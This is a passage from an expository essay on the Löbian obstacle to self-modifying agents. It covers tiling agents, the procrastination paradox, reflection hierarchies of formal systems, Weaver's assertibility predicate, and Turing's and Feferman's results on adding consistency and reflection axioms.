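Suppose the successor keeps the agent's own system, so that F′ = F, and F proves the premise. One instance of the premise is that, on a morning when the gauge shows a flood, the river road is at least as good as the hill road if F proves that it is. Since F proves this instance, by Löb's theorem F also proves that the river road *is* at least as good, and hence that 0 ≥ 9.5. The same argument works for every action and every observation. Fallenstein and Soares observe that the agent would therefore prove that its successor's fallback policy is the worst of all possible policies.

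A designer can use the diagonal lemma to extend standard set theory with axioms to the effect that whatever the extended system proves is true. But the extended system is inconsistent, so an agent using it could prove that any upgrade is an improvement. If the agent uses standard set theory without those axioms, and the theory is consistent, the agent can't prove the premise that whatever the theory proves is true, so it can't use the argument to approve the upgrade.

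The agent faces the same difficulty even if it leaves its program alone, so the difficulty doesn't depend on the new suggester being clever or strange. In this model, leaving the program alone is also an action that determines which agent will exist tomorrow. To justify that action by the same argument, the agent needs the same premise about its own future proofs.

### Trust without prediction

The delivery agent can avoid this problem if the gauge has only two readings, "dry" and "flood". Before upgrading, it can run the new suggester on both. If the suggester returns the river road and a proof when given "dry", the agent can check that proof. It then has its own proof in F that the river road is at least as good on dry days, and no longer needs a general principle about provable sentences. After doing the same for "flood", it can accept the upgrade.

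In doing so, the agent has made all of its successor's decisions in advance. This is impractical if the gauge has a billion readings, and it defeats the purpose if the successor is supposed to find proofs that the agent could not find itself. The Vingean principle, named after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, requires that an agent be able to approve a successor without working out exactly what it will do. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares describe the aim as reliable reasoning about future versions of an agent, even ones far more intelligent than the present version. People often reason this way informally. A club player can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing any of the champion's moves in advance, and would have to play as well as the champion to predict them all.

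Under the Vingean principle, the agent may reason about "every action the successor takes" but cannot count on knowing what those actions will be. By reading the successor's code, it can establish that the motors start only after the verifier accepts a proof. It therefore knows that a proof will exist but doesn't have the proof. The agent could still trust the proof's conclusion if it could inspect the proof beforehand or if F could prove its own reflection principle. The Vingean principle means it can't count on the first, and Löb's theorem rules out the second, so it cannot simply trust the successor.

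### A faster proof checker

The obstacle can block even an upgrade that only makes the agent think faster. Let A be a simple Gödel machine with a fixed amount of time for some task. It spends half of this time checking pairs, each with a program and a purported proof that the program would do better at the task. If A finds a correct proof, it turns itself into that program. Otherwise, it spends the other half running its ordinary problem solver.

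Suppose A can examine 1,000 pairs. One of the programs it considers is B, a copy of A whose proof checker is twice as fast, so B can examine 2,000 pairs. B looks like an obvious improvement, and such gains could compound. A machine might spend a quarter of its time doubling the speed of its search and the next eighth doubling it again, and then find a problem solver that the original search would never have reached.

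To prove that B is better, A has to account for the 1,000 extra pairs. Suppose one of them consists of a program C and a purported proof P that C is better than B. Call the pair safe if P is incorrect or C really is better than B. A can prove that any particular pair is safe by checking P, since P either contains a mistake or proves that C is better. But checking all the extra pairs uses up the time that the faster checker was supposed to save.

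F cannot prove that correct proofs have true conclusions, so A cannot justify trusting B simply by showing that B accepts only correct proofs. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length creates a further problem. If B would examine a sufficiently rich set of purported proofs about C, A can prove in advance that every pairing of C with one of those proofs is safe only if it can prove directly that C is better than B. In that case, A might as well plan to turn into C without the extra search.

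This informal argument shows that the obvious justification for adopting a faster checker is unavailable to a Gödel machine, not that the machine can never adopt one. A could adopt the faster checker, commit to examining no more pairs than before, and give the saved time to the problem solver. It would then have to prove that the problem solver does better with more time, which may be easy. The same caution applies to Schmidhuber's example of a machine that speeds up a subroutine of its proof searcher. The machine can easily prove that the change saves time, but whether extra time for the proof searcher is useful depends on the rewrites that the searcher later makes.

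### What the obstacle leaves open

If the gauge is accurate and the delivery agent's successor takes the river road on the nine days in ten when it is dry, the expected utility is 9.95 a day, compared with 9.5 without the upgrade. Löb's theorem gives no reason to expect a worse result. If F is sound, every proof that the successor acts on has a true conclusion, and the agent forgoes 0.45 a day only because it can't prove beforehand that those conclusions will be true.

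Some rewrites don't require trust in future proofs. The successor of the request-answering machine, for instance, would never act on a proof. An agent can also swap one program for another that sends the same outputs at the same times but uses less memory. It has to prove only that the two programs behave alike, not that their behavior is good.

The request-answering machine also avoided a problem that Fallenstein and Soares found in Gödel machines. A Gödel machine has to prove that a rewrite is strictly better than carrying on unchanged. But F cannot prove its own consistency, and a machine using an inconsistent system might accept any policy, including, by luck, the best one. So the machine may be unable to prove that any rewrite beats carrying on. The speed of the request-answering machine's input port limited what it could achieve, however lucky it was.

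Another way around the problem is to give the successor weaker axioms. Standard set theory proves that every theorem of PA is true of the natural numbers, so an agent that reasons in set theory can use the missing premise for a successor that reasons in PA. But the successor can prove less than the agent, and by this method it can approve only successors that are weaker still.

### Does the obstacle matter in practice?

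The obstacle may be an artifact of the model, since few people expect to build an agent that acts only when it has a proof. In 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker considering whether to fund MIRI, had twelve anonymous reviewers assess three papers by MIRI researchers. Soares (2016) replied point by point in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*. One reviewer thought the obstacle was probably not a problem for agents that reason with probabilities and judge their own reliability from evidence, as people do. Another expected future agents to be heuristic reasoners that use logic when it is useful, and suggested easier solutions, such as adding enough reflection axioms for any chosen number of successors or dividing the agent into modules that it could improve separately.

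Soares agreed that practical systems would almost certainly not be based on logic, and that sound probabilistic reasoning would probably not meet the same difficulty, since people more or less trust themselves most of the time. He defended the logical model as a simple setting for studying a gap in the theory of reasoning. Of the proposed solutions, he said that MIRI had tried a modular approach and quickly found that it did not help, and that adding a finite number of reflection axioms treated the symptom without explaining it. He also argued that a heuristic approximating a method that doesn't work probably won't work well either.

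That last argument assumes that a heuristic reasoner approximates an agent that acts on proofs alone, which need not be true. The evidence is mixed. Fallenstein and Soares report that a system by Paul Christiano and colleagues, which used probabilities to get around the obstacle, suffered from the procrastination paradox, in which an agent puts off a task forever, in almost the same form as proof-based systems. On the other hand, in *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noting in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would preserve their properties when they modify themselves. So switching to probabilities removes the Löbian obstacle, but an agent still needs some positive reason to trust its successor.

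Christiano, who had helped to refine the tiling draft, thinks experience can give an agent reason to trust its successor. In Arbital's *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, he imagines an agent that shares our values and estimates every quantity as well as we do. One of those quantities is how much good a successor would do, so the agent would not predictably overrate or underrate the successor, and it would need no axiom of self-trust. He argues that people have no such axiom either, and trust themselves as far as they have observed themselves to be trustworthy. He would have an agent treat its own judgments like those of a wise colleague, as evidence that further evidence can overturn. If it learns that it gives a sentence Y a probability of 49 percent, and also that Y is true, it should start believing Y.

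One worry is that a long series of rewrites would require near certainty at every step. Christiano replies that the series need not be long. Ten changes that each raise efficiency by 30 percent make a system more than 13 times as efficient, and by then the original is obsolete, so he has in mind tens of changes rather than billions. Earlier versions can also monitor their successors. If more certainty is needed, an AI that reasons as well as people do could work out how to get it. Another worry is that designers might omit some valid pattern of reasoning, which the agent and all its successors would then reject as an error. Christiano doubts this, because an agent that wants to predict well will tend to accept whatever reasoning leads to correct predictions.

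Much of Christiano's argument depends on the agent he assumes at the start. If an agent can already estimate its successor's value as well as a person can, it will have no trouble with the decision, but the question was how an agent could come to make such estimates. Christiano acknowledges part of this gap, writing that it is still unclear how an agent learns that a source is trustworthy. A track record is also weaker evidence when the successor differs greatly from anything the agent has observed.

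Still, he persuaded at least one researcher to take delegation more seriously. *Trustworthy automated philosophy?*, a reply to his essay, proposes a three-stage plan. People would build an agent with human-level ability in mathematical philosophy and let it improve itself some tens of times, until it was perhaps 10 or 100 times as capable. That agent would then design a decision-making method reliable enough for unlimited self-improvement. The plan still faces the problem of trust, because the early improvements have to go well without the method that the last stage is meant to provide.

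Attempts to put self-verification into working software have run into more ordinary problems. Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a reflection principle in HOL, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. According to MIRI's *New paper*, they met difficulties that earlier theoretical work had not made obvious, the most important of which came from how HOL handles general types. An outside reviewer pointed out in 2016 that they had not yet tried the method on a self-updating program. Soares agreed, and said the follow-on project was going slowly because HOL itself needed more development.

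A designer might also keep one level of the system fixed, either the learning algorithm or the verifier and its axioms, while the programs it produces could become very capable. This may be enough for someone who wants a powerful system for a limited purpose and doesn't need it to redesign itself completely. But it avoids the problem only if the agent no longer has to justify each new suggester by proof, because the premise is still missing when the delivery agent's upgrade leaves the axioms, verifier and fallback policy unchanged. The designers would instead allow the changes in advance, relying on their own belief that F is sound. They would also have to restrict what the agent may build, because an agent that can't alter its own verifier might still construct a second machine with a different one.

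## Can the agent justify rewriting itself without end?

Löb's theorem stops an agent from proving the reflection principle for its own formal system, but not for every other system. A designer could therefore give each successor a different system and try to ensure that each system proves the reflection principle for the next. To be useful, the series would have to go on forever without the systems becoming too weak or proving false statements.

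### A stack of systems

The simplest series, which Fallenstein and Soares take from Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft on tiling agents, runs downward. T₀ is ZFC, the standard set theory. T₁ adds the reflection principle for T₀, T₂ adds the reflection principle for T₁, and so on. All these systems can be proved consistent if we add one axiom to ZFC, which says that a certain very large infinite number exists.

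A delivery agent that reasons in T₇ can approve the flood-gauge upgrade if the new verifier checks proofs in T₆. The upgraded agent can then approve a successor that uses T₅. After seven rewrites, the agent reasons in T₀ and cannot approve another rewrite in this way.

Starting with a higher-numbered system only postpones the end. A designer can extend the numbering past the finite numbers with a system T_ω that contains every Tₙ, but the successor of an agent using T_ω must use some particular Tₙ. Each later successor must then use a lower-numbered system, so the rewrites still come to an end, even if n is a billion.

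T₅₀ might be enough if Christiano is right that an agent needs only tens of rewrites. But in Fallenstein and Soares's model, an agent needs to trust its future proofs even when it doesn't rewrite itself, so it could use up a level with every decision. Fifty levels might then last the delivery agent only fifty days. Each successor can also prove less than the agent that built it.

An agent cannot justify endless rewriting by alternating between two systems that prove each other consistent. Łełyk and Walsh (2025) point out in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* that if T proves U consistent and U proves T consistent, then T proves its own consistency. T can prove that if T contained a contradiction, U could check it and so prove T inconsistent. Since U also proves T consistent, U would then be inconsistent, contradicting T's proof that U is consistent. The same argument works for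 a cycle of any length, so an endless series needs infinitely many different systems.

### The button that nobody presses

Suppose an agent's only goal is for someone to press a certain button, no matter when. At each step the agent can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, its program stays the same and it faces the same choice at the next step.

The agent might reason, "If I do nothing now, then at the next step I will either press the button or have found a proof that it will get pressed anyway. Either way, it gets pressed, so I can safely do nothing now." The agent can reason the same way at every later step, so it never presses the button, a result called the procrastination paradox.

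In the suggester-verifier model, pressing the button is the fallback action and has utility 1, while doing nothing has the utility of whatever the agent does next. If the agent's formal system proves its own reflection principle, the suggester can always prove that doing nothing is at least as good as pressing. The verifier accepts this proof every time, so the agent can delay forever. Such a system is inconsistent, but the argument for delay relies only on sufficient trust in the successor's reasoning, not on the inconsistency.

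An agent that reasons in plain ZFC cannot complete this argument, so it presses the button instead. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the solution to the paradox in ZFC. Any way around the obstacle must avoid reintroducing the paradox.

The stack prevents endless delay. An agent using T₇ may do nothing, because it can trust a successor that uses T₆, and the next few agents may do the same. But the agent using T₀ has no further argument for delay, so it presses the button, at most seven steps late.

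### Series that never run out

A series of theories can also run upward, with no last member. Let W₀ be PA with the reflection principle for W₁, let W₁ be PA with the reflection principle for W₂, and so on. The definition looks circular because each theory depends on the next. Stiennon, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, reports a result of Will Sawin and Fallenstein that exactly one series fits a definition of this kind.

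Unfortunately, the systems in it are inconsistent. They are all defined the same way, so adding 1 to every index in a proof of 0 = 1 in W₀ gives a proof of 0 = 1 in W₁. W₀ can prove this, and it also has the axiom that if W₁ proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1. W₀ therefore proves its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff repaired the series by attaching a condition to each axiom. Let ψ(n) be the statement that n is not the code of a proof of a contradiction in ZFC. The new axioms of Wₙ have the form

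ψ(n) → (□ₙ₊₁φ → φ),

where □ₙ₊₁ is provability in Wₙ₊₁. For any particular n, a machine can check ψ(n), so Wₙ can prove it and obtain the reflection principle for Wₙ₊₁. But showing that the index can always go up by 1 would require ψ(n) for every n at once, which amounts to the consistency of ZFC. The argument that made the first version inconsistent therefore fails. The new series never ends, and every system in it includes all of PA.

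However, the systems prove something false. W₀ can still prove that if ψ(n) holds for every n, a contradiction follows. It therefore proves that some number codes a contradiction in ZFC, even though it also proves, for each particular number, that this number does not. If ZFC is consistent, then W₀ is consistent too, but it proves the false statement that ZFC is inconsistent. Łełyk and Walsh describe a similar series by the logician Albert Visser, in which each system proves every instance of the reflection principle for the next. Those systems are also consistent but unsound.

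An agent using W₀ would also fail to press the button, because it and every agent after it can trust their successors about everything, including the claim that somebody will press the button later.

No cleverer condition would help. Take any endless series of systems that a program can generate, each of which proves the whole reflection principle for the next. Give each system to an idealized agent that can search through infinitely many proofs, and let every agent press the button unless its system proves that a later agent will press it. Any agent in the series can reason about the next one:

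1. The next agent either presses the button or has a proof that a later agent will.
2. If there is such a proof, then by the reflection principle a later agent really will press the button.
3. So in either case, somebody after me will press it.

After proving this, the agent does nothing. Every other agent does the same, so no agent presses the button, and each system has proved a falsehood. Each system in an endless series can fully trust the next only if the systems are unsound.

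### A sound series for a limited kind of claim

A sound series has to settle for less trust. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes one that came out of a MIRI workshop in December 2013, where she worked on it with Christiano. It uses the same condition ψ(n), but replaces the reflection principle with a statement of consistency:

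Sₙ is PA with the axiom ψ(n) → Con(Sₙ₊₁).

As before, Sₙ can check ψ(n) for its own n, so it proves that Sₙ₊₁ is consistent.

If Sₙ₊₁ is consistent, then its theorems of the form "for every l, R(l)" are true, provided a machine can check R(l) for any given l. Suppose one of these theorems were false. Then R(l) would fail for some particular l, and checking that case would give a proof in Sₙ₊₁ that it fails. Since Sₙ₊₁ also proves R(l) for every l, it would contradict itself. Sₙ can carry out this argument, so it proves that every theorem of Sₙ₊₁ of this form is true.

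"The AI does no harm up to time l" can serve as R(l) if the world is computable. Only a limited amount of computation can happen before time l, so a machine could in principle simulate the world up to then and check for harm. An agent that uses Sₙ can therefore approve a successor that acts only when Sₙ₊₁ proves its action harmless for every l. That successor can approve another in the same way, and so on without end.

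To see why the systems are consistent, suppose that ZFC is inconsistent, and let n be the smallest code of a contradiction in it. Then ψ(n) is false, so the extra axiom adds nothing and Sₙ is equivalent to PA. Sₙ₋₁ is PA with Con(PA), Sₙ₋₂ is PA with Con(Sₙ₋₁), and so on back to S₀. ZFC proves that each of these systems is consistent. ZFC therefore proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, then S₀ is consistent, or equivalently, that if S₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent.

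If S₀ were inconsistent, ZFC could prove this and, from it, prove its own consistency. A consistent ZFC cannot do that, so if ZFC is consistent, S₀ is too. Each later system is then also consistent, because an inconsistent Sₙ₊₁ would make Sₙ inconsistent. All the extra axioms are therefore true, so the whole series is sound.

No record up to a particular time can show that "Somebody presses the button at some time" is false. Sₙ's argument about Sₙ₊₁ does not cover statements of this form, so these agents cannot use it to justify delay, and they press the button.

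### From avoiding harm to earning reward

An agent whose only goal is to do no harm can achieve it by doing nothing, so a useful agent needs a richer goal. Fallenstein and Soares show that a sum of rewards over an endless future can be put in the right form if later rewards are weighted less and the weights add up to a finite total.

Suppose each day's reward is between 0 and 1, and the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which add up to 2. The agent wants to know whether plan A is worth at least as much as plan B. After four days, plan A has earned a weighted total of 1.2 and plan B has earned 1.4. The remaining weights add up to 1/8. Even if plan A earned the maximum every day from then on and plan B earned nothing, A would reach only 1.325, so four days are enough to refute the claim that A is worth at least as much as B.

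If A is worse than B, some finite number of days will always give a refutation like this. "A is at least as good as B" is therefore equivalent to the claim that no finite number of days refutes it. When the weights and rewards are fractions a machine can calculate, this claim has the form Sₙ can handle. An agent can then approve successors that improve on the fallback policy as well as ones that avoid harm.

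The button is no problem for this agent either. With these weights, pressing it today is worth 1 and pressing it tomorrow is worth 1/2, so a sound system whose description of the situation is true cannot prove that waiting is as good as pressing. But discounting restricts the utility function. An agent that does not care when something happens has no such weights, and giving it some would change its goal.

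### What the sound series leaves out

The agents in the sound series still lose some theorems, since Sₙ proves everything that Sₙ₊₁ proves and also proves that Sₙ₊₁ is consistent. But the total loss may be small. Logicians measure a system's strength by an ordinal, which roughly indicates how long an ordering the system can use for induction. Fallenstein points out that ordinals cannot decrease forever, so from some point on, all the systems have the same strength in this sense. She conjectured that they all have the strength of PA but had not checked.

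The other limitation is that PA cannot prove for all n at once that Sₙ proves Sₙ₊₁ consistent, though it can prove this for each particular n. Designers who accept that ZFC is consistent can see that every approval in the series will go through, but an agent relying on PA can only verify the approvals one at a time.

Łełyk and Walsh discuss this more generally. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay had already shown that there is a computable series of sound systems in which each member proves the next one consistent. They also showed that PA cannot prove the single statement that every member of such a series does this. The gap is therefore not a defect of Fallenstein's condition.

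Trust can go a little further than claims that something never happens. Łełyk and Walsh cite earlier work by Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh showing that there is a computable series of systems in which each system is right about claims of the form "some number passes this check" and proves that the next system is right about them too. If the agents are ordinary programs, "somebody will press the button" is a claim of this kind. An agent that waited because of a proof of this claim would at least be correct that somebody presses the button later.

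The limit arises with claims of the form "for some x, every y passes this check". No program can list a series of systems that are all correct about such claims and each prove that the next is correct about them. The idealized button agents show why, because each presses only if an endless search finds nothing, so "some agent presses" means "for some agent, every proof fails to be the one it is looking for". Łełyk and Walsh construct series that go beyond this limit, but no program can list their systems, so they are of little use to an agent that has to write its successor's program.

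### One system with an unspecified number

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's tiling draft also has a construction that lets every agent use the same system. They call it parametric polymorphism. It adds to PA a symbol κ, which stands for some number, without any axiom specifying which. For each formula φ(κ), the system has the axiom

if κ > 0, then □φ(κ) → φ(κ − 1),

where □ is provability in this very system. A proof of φ(κ) thus gives the agent a slightly weaker conclusion, with κ − 1 in place of κ. When φ does not mention κ, the conclusion is φ itself, but the agent can draw it only if κ > 0, which the system does not prove.

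Suppose every agent must prove that its action leads to no harm in the next κ steps, counting from the moment it acts. The current agent wants to build a successor, which takes one harmless step. It knows that the successor will act only after proving that there will be no harm in the κ steps counted from the successor's own action. From this, the current agent can conclude that the successor will do no harm for κ − 1 steps. Adding the building step gives κ harmless steps, which is what the current agent had to prove. If κ is 0, it has nothing to prove. The successor can approve a third agent by the same argument, with the same system and the same standard of proof.

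The axioms are consistent because they hold whatever number κ stands for, which we can prove by induction. They are trivially true if κ is 0. Suppose they are true when κ is 5. Then everything the system proves is also true when κ is 5, so if the system proves φ(κ), φ(5) is true. When κ is 6, κ − 1 is 5, so the axioms hold for 6 as well. The same step works from any number to the next.

For the same reason, if an agent proves that no harm will occur in the next κ steps, and the rest of its axioms are true, then no harm will ever occur. Someone reasoning from outside the system can draw this conclusion, but the agent cannot.

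Suppose the goal is for somebody to press the button within κ steps. The agent cannot prove that waiting achieves this, because the proof would have to hold even when κ is 0 and no time is left. So it presses the button immediately. If anything, the agent is now too impatient, because it would also refuse to build a successor that was certain to press the button one step later. It is also unclear what κ would mean to an actual agent, since nothing in the agent's world corresponds to κ.

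### Acting on what is assertible

A different approach changes what an agent is allowed to act on. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, Weaver (2013) imagines a machine M that may take a certain action once it has proved a sentence A. M builds an assistant that reasons in the same system F, and the assistant reports that it has proved A. Because of the Löbian obstacle, M must still check the proof line by line, although it already knows what the result will be.

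Weaver shows that one easy fix, letting M act whenever it can prove that A is provable, leaves some cases out. Suppose the action requires a proof that B(n) holds for every n. M might prove that F can prove each of B(0), B(1), B(2) and so on, without being able to prove that B(n) holds for every n. Or it might prove "A, or F proves A" without being able to prove either half.

Deleting every mention of provability would be worse. PA proves the second incompleteness theorem, that if PA proves Con(PA), then PA proves 0 = 1. Without the references to provability, the theorem becomes "if PA is consistent, then 0 = 1", which is false.

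Weaver's solution is to add a predicate for being *assertible*. A sentence is assertible if there is a perfect rational justification for it. In mathematics this means a proof in the ordinary sense of a correct and convincing argument, which need not belong to any particular formal system. The axioms include:

- If A, then A is assertible.
- If "A implies B" is assertible and A is assertible, then B is assertible.
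- If B(n) is assertible for every n, then "for every n, B(n)" is assertible.

A further axiom makes all the other axioms assertible. The extended system can then prove that each of its own theorems is assertible, because its axioms are assertible and its rules of inference derive only assertible sentences from assertible ones.

This does not conflict with Löb's theorem, because Weaver leaves out the principle that if A is assertible, then A. Including it would cause a contradiction. Take a sentence L that is equivalent to "L is not assertible". If L were true, the first axiom would make it assertible, which contradicts L. So L is false. With the missing principle, L could not be assertible, since an assertible L would be true. But then L would be true after all. (Weaver also gives up the assumption that every sentence about assertibility is either true or false, because it would let the system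 prove that a contradiction is assertible.)

A proof that A is assertible does not let M act, because the action requires A itself. Weaver therefore adds a rule that if A permits an action, so does "A is assertible". When the assistant reports that F proves A, M can now infer that A is assertible and take the action without going through the proof. The axioms also cover the cases that the easy fix left out.

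The rule is part of M's design, and M does not prove that the rule is safe. Weaver proves a theorem that gives the designers support for it. If F is sound, the extended system never proves a false sentence of arithmetic, or that such a sentence is assertible, or that it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on. The consistency of F would not be enough. If F is PA plus the negation of Con(PA), the extended system proves that 0 = 1 is assertible, and M could then justify any action.

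So the weaker notion permits action, but only because the designers already believe that F is sound. They have put this belief, which M could not have as an axiom, into M's rule for acting.

### An assistant that thinks but does not act

Approving a successor is harder than using an assistant's report, because M has to trust every decision the successor will make. One of Weaver's suggestions is to let the second agent only look for proofs, while M takes all the actions. For an agent that modifies itself, this could mean that it is allowed to rewrite the parts of its program that look for proofs but not the part that decides when to act.

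This arrangement passes the button test. If M is an ordinary program, whether it will eventually press the button is a question of arithmetic. If F is sound, M cannot prove that waiting leads to a press, or that this is assertible, unless waiting does lead to a press. However, the agent can never improve its rule for acting or hand over its work completely.

Weaver also gives a version in which the successors act. It uses an endless list of symbols κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, ... for natural numbers, with axioms that make each number exactly 1 greater than the next. No ordinary natural numbers satisfy all the axioms, since counting down from any number ends at 0. But any finite set of the axioms is consistent, and a proof of a contradiction could use only finitely many of them, so the full set is consistent too.

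All the agents use the same formal system. The first agent must prove that its action makes the goal assertible κ₁ times over, where twice over means it is assertible that the goal is assertible. The second agent must prove that its own action makes the goal assertible κ₂ times over, where κ₂ is one less than κ₁. The first agent knows that the second will have this proof, which makes it assertible that the goal is assertible κ₂ times over. This adds one level, giving the κ₁ levels the first agent needs to approve the second.

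This version seems to bring the button problem back. Weaver's argument requires the first agent to prove that the second will act, but handing the job to a third agent counts as acting. The argument does not depend on the goal, so the agents could keep handing over the button forever, each with a valid proof that doing so makes the goal assertible the required number of times. Weaver's theorem about false sentences does not help, because it covers only ordinary numbers of repetitions.

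Weaver calls his solution nonstandard and suggests thinking of κ₁ as some unspecified very large number. He finds Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's two constructions similarly nonstandard, and doubts that the problem as they pose it has a standard solution.

### Beliefs that the agent does not know it has

In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Ahrenbach (2024) argues that most of the logics philosophers and game theorists use for knowledge and belief become inconsistent when an agent can consider sentences about its own beliefs, because these logics satisfy the conditions for Löb's theorem. The proof also requires that the agent believes all the theorems of the logic, believes what follows from its beliefs, and, whenever it believes something, believes that it does.

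Ahrenbach drops the last condition. In his preferred logic, the agent's beliefs are consistent, everything it knows is true and believed, and it believes φ only if it does not believe that it fails to know φ. In a weaker version, it believes φ only if it does not *know* that it fails to know φ. In both logics, an agent may believe p without believing that it believes p.

He gives a small example to show that Löb's theorem no longer follows. Suppose the agent considers only one situation possible, in which p is false and the agent does not believe p. In that situation "if I believe p, then p" is true, since the agent does not believe p. So the agent believes this sentence but does not believe p. If Löb's theorem applied, an agent that believed the sentence would also have to believe p.

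This looks like exactly the kind of self-trust that the delivery agent lacks. But Ahrenbach's logics still have a serious problem if they include the self-referential sentences that he wants them to handle. They keep the axiom that whatever the agent knows is true, and the rule that the agent knows every theorem. Let D be a sentence equivalent to "the agent does not know D":

1. If the agent knows D, then D is true, so the agent does not know D. It follows that the agent does not know D.
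2. That is equivalent to D, so D is a theorem.
3. The agent knows every theorem, so it knows D. This contradicts line 1.

The argument does not depend on the condition that Ahrenbach dropped. His small example shows that the logic is consistent when it has no sentence like D, so it does not settle the case he cares about. He could avoid the contradiction by weakening his assumptions about knowledge while keeping his account of belief.

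Even then, it is unclear what the agent could do with its beliefs. The logic has no general principle that the agent's beliefs are true, much less that a successor's are. The agent can learn from the successor's code what would make the successor reach a conclusion, but not whether that conclusion would count as knowledge. Ahrenbach gives no rule connecting belief with action, so it is impossible to say whether his agents would press the button. He leaves to future research how they would behave in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a standard game about cooperation.

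His change also does not fit an agent whose beliefs are the theorems of a system such as PA. The condition he drops is one of Löb's three conditions on provability, and it holds for PA because PA can check proofs.

### Weaker arithmetic

An agent could lose that ability by using a weaker arithmetic. Logicians have constructed systems that prove their own consistency. Some leave out the axiom that every number has a successor, and others leave out the guarantee that any two numbers have a product. The second incompleteness theorem does not apply to these systems in its usual form. Some of them can still prove reworded versions of every PA theorem about all numbers whose individual cases a machine can check.

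For a self-modifying agent, though, consistency is useful mainly because it supports trust in claims such as "this program never does harm". In Fallenstein's series, the step from consistency to trust turns any counterexample into a proof, and the number that encodes the proof is usually much larger than the counterexample. A system that cannot prove that larger numbers exist may be unable to take this step. The agent would then know that its successor's system is consistent but could not conclude that the successor is safe.

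## Can the agent come to know truths its first axioms do not prove?

An agent that adds Con(F) to its axioms can prove a truth that F cannot. It could then keep adding axioms, so its first axioms do not determine what it will eventually prove. But there is still a limit to what it can prove if it chooses its new axioms by a computable rule and gets no outside information.

Suppose the agent starts with a system F₀, replaces it with F₁, then with F₂, and so on. It may also rewrite its rule for picking the next system. The original program determines all of this behavior, so anyone with the program could run it and print each theorem as it appears. The theorems that the agent and all its later versions ever prove therefore form one computably enumerable set.

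If all these theorems are true, there must be truths the agent never proves. For every program p, either "p halts" or "p never halts" is true. If the agent eventually proved every true sentence of these two forms, we could decide whether p halts by running the agent until it proved one of them. That would solve the halting problem, which no program can do. The agent can prove every true sentence of the form "p halts", so it must miss some truths of the form "p never halts".

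Rewriting the rule more often or more cleverly makes no difference, because running the original program reproduces every rewrite. The agent may still keep proving new truths forever.

### Adding consistency again and again

*Truth and Turing* points out that nobody would work in PA while believing that Con(PA) was false. An agent that relies on PA therefore has a good reason to add Con(PA). Turing (1939) studied the effect of repeating this step. Let T₀ be PA, T₁ be T₀ with Con(T₀), T₂ be T₁ with Con(T₁), and so on. If PA is sound, all these systems are sound, and each is stronger than the one before.

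The series can continue beyond the systems Tₙ. Let T_ω be the system with all the axioms of every Tₙ. It cannot prove its own consistency either, so adding Con(T_ω) gives a stronger system, T_ω₊₁, and the process can repeat. The subscripts are ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity. These systems grow stronger at each step, whereas those in the previous section grew weaker from one agent to the next so that each agent could trust its successor.

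An agent cannot write down infinitely many axioms, so at stage ω it needs a program that lists them. Many programs list the same axioms, and the choice among them greatly affects what the agent can prove at the next stage. Turing proved that for every true sentence of the form "p never halts", some choice of listing program lets T_ω₊₁ prove the sentence. A simple procedure finds that listing program, given p.

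The proof depends on a trick, though the result looks like a way around incompleteness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Proof Theory* points out that the same trick works with a single consistency axiom. Let L be a program that lists the axioms of PA and runs p for one more step after each axiom. If p ever halts, L adds "0 = 1" to the list.

- If p never halts, L lists exactly the axioms of PA.
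- If p halts, the system that L lists is inconsistent.

So PA can prove that if L's system is consistent, then p never halts. An agent that adds "L's system is consistent" to PA can therefore prove that p never halts.

The new axiom looks like Con(PA), but the agent can't tell that L lists only the axioms of PA unless it already knows that p never halts. If p does halt, the agent has added a false axiom. Turing's proof builds the same trick into the program for stage ω, and the infinitely many consistency axioms before that stage contribute nothing to the result. For this reason, *Truth and Turing* calls the gain in mathematical knowledge illusory.

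### Reaching every truth of arithmetic

Turing also hoped to prove more complicated truths, such as "this program halts on every input". For this he used the reflection principle, □φ → φ, instead of consistency. It is not enough. Take any instance of the principle for a sound system:

- If the system proves φ, the instance follows from φ, so it adds nothing new.
- If the system does not prove φ, then □φ is false. The instance follows from the fact that a search for a proof of φ never halts.

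However many times the agent adds reflection in this form, everything it can prove follows from PA and the true sentences of the form "p never halts". Goodstein's theorem, for instance, does not follow from these, so the agent cannot prove it this way.

In 1962 the logician Solomon Feferman showed that a slightly stronger principle, uniform reflection, is enough. It has an axiom for each formula φ(x), stating that for every number x, if the system proves φ(x), then φ(x) holds. PA proves that each particular Goodstein sequence reaches zero, and it also proves that it has such a proof for every starting number. With uniform reflection for PA, the agent can conclude in one step that all the sequences reach zero, which is Goodstein's theorem.

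Feferman's completeness theorem states that every true sentence of arithmetic has a proof in some system reached from PA by repeating uniform reflection along a suitably described ordinal. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, worked out how many steps this takes. Suppose a true sentence has 2n + 1 alternating phrases "for every" and "there is", starting with "for every", followed by a checkable claim about some numbers. Then ωⁿ + 1 steps are enough to prove it, but ωⁿ steps are too few for some such sentences.

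In one of their proofs, they construct, for any sentence φ, a program that orders numbers so that φ is true exactly when the order contains no infinite descending sequence. Repeating reflection along this order allows the agent to use induction along it, and the agent can then prove φ. But the agent has good reason to do this only if the order has no infinite descending sequence, and so only if φ is true. If φ is false, the resulting system may be inconsistent.

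The designers could choose one path in advance, but if a program generates it, the theorems along it form a computably enumerable set, which omits some truths of arithmetic. Feferman proved that uniform reflection yields every truth of arithmetic along some paths. However, *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) notes that no formula of arithmetic can define these paths, so no program can generate them. The agent can still learn new truths by following ordinals that it has independent grounds to accept, as in the step that led to Goodstein's theorem.

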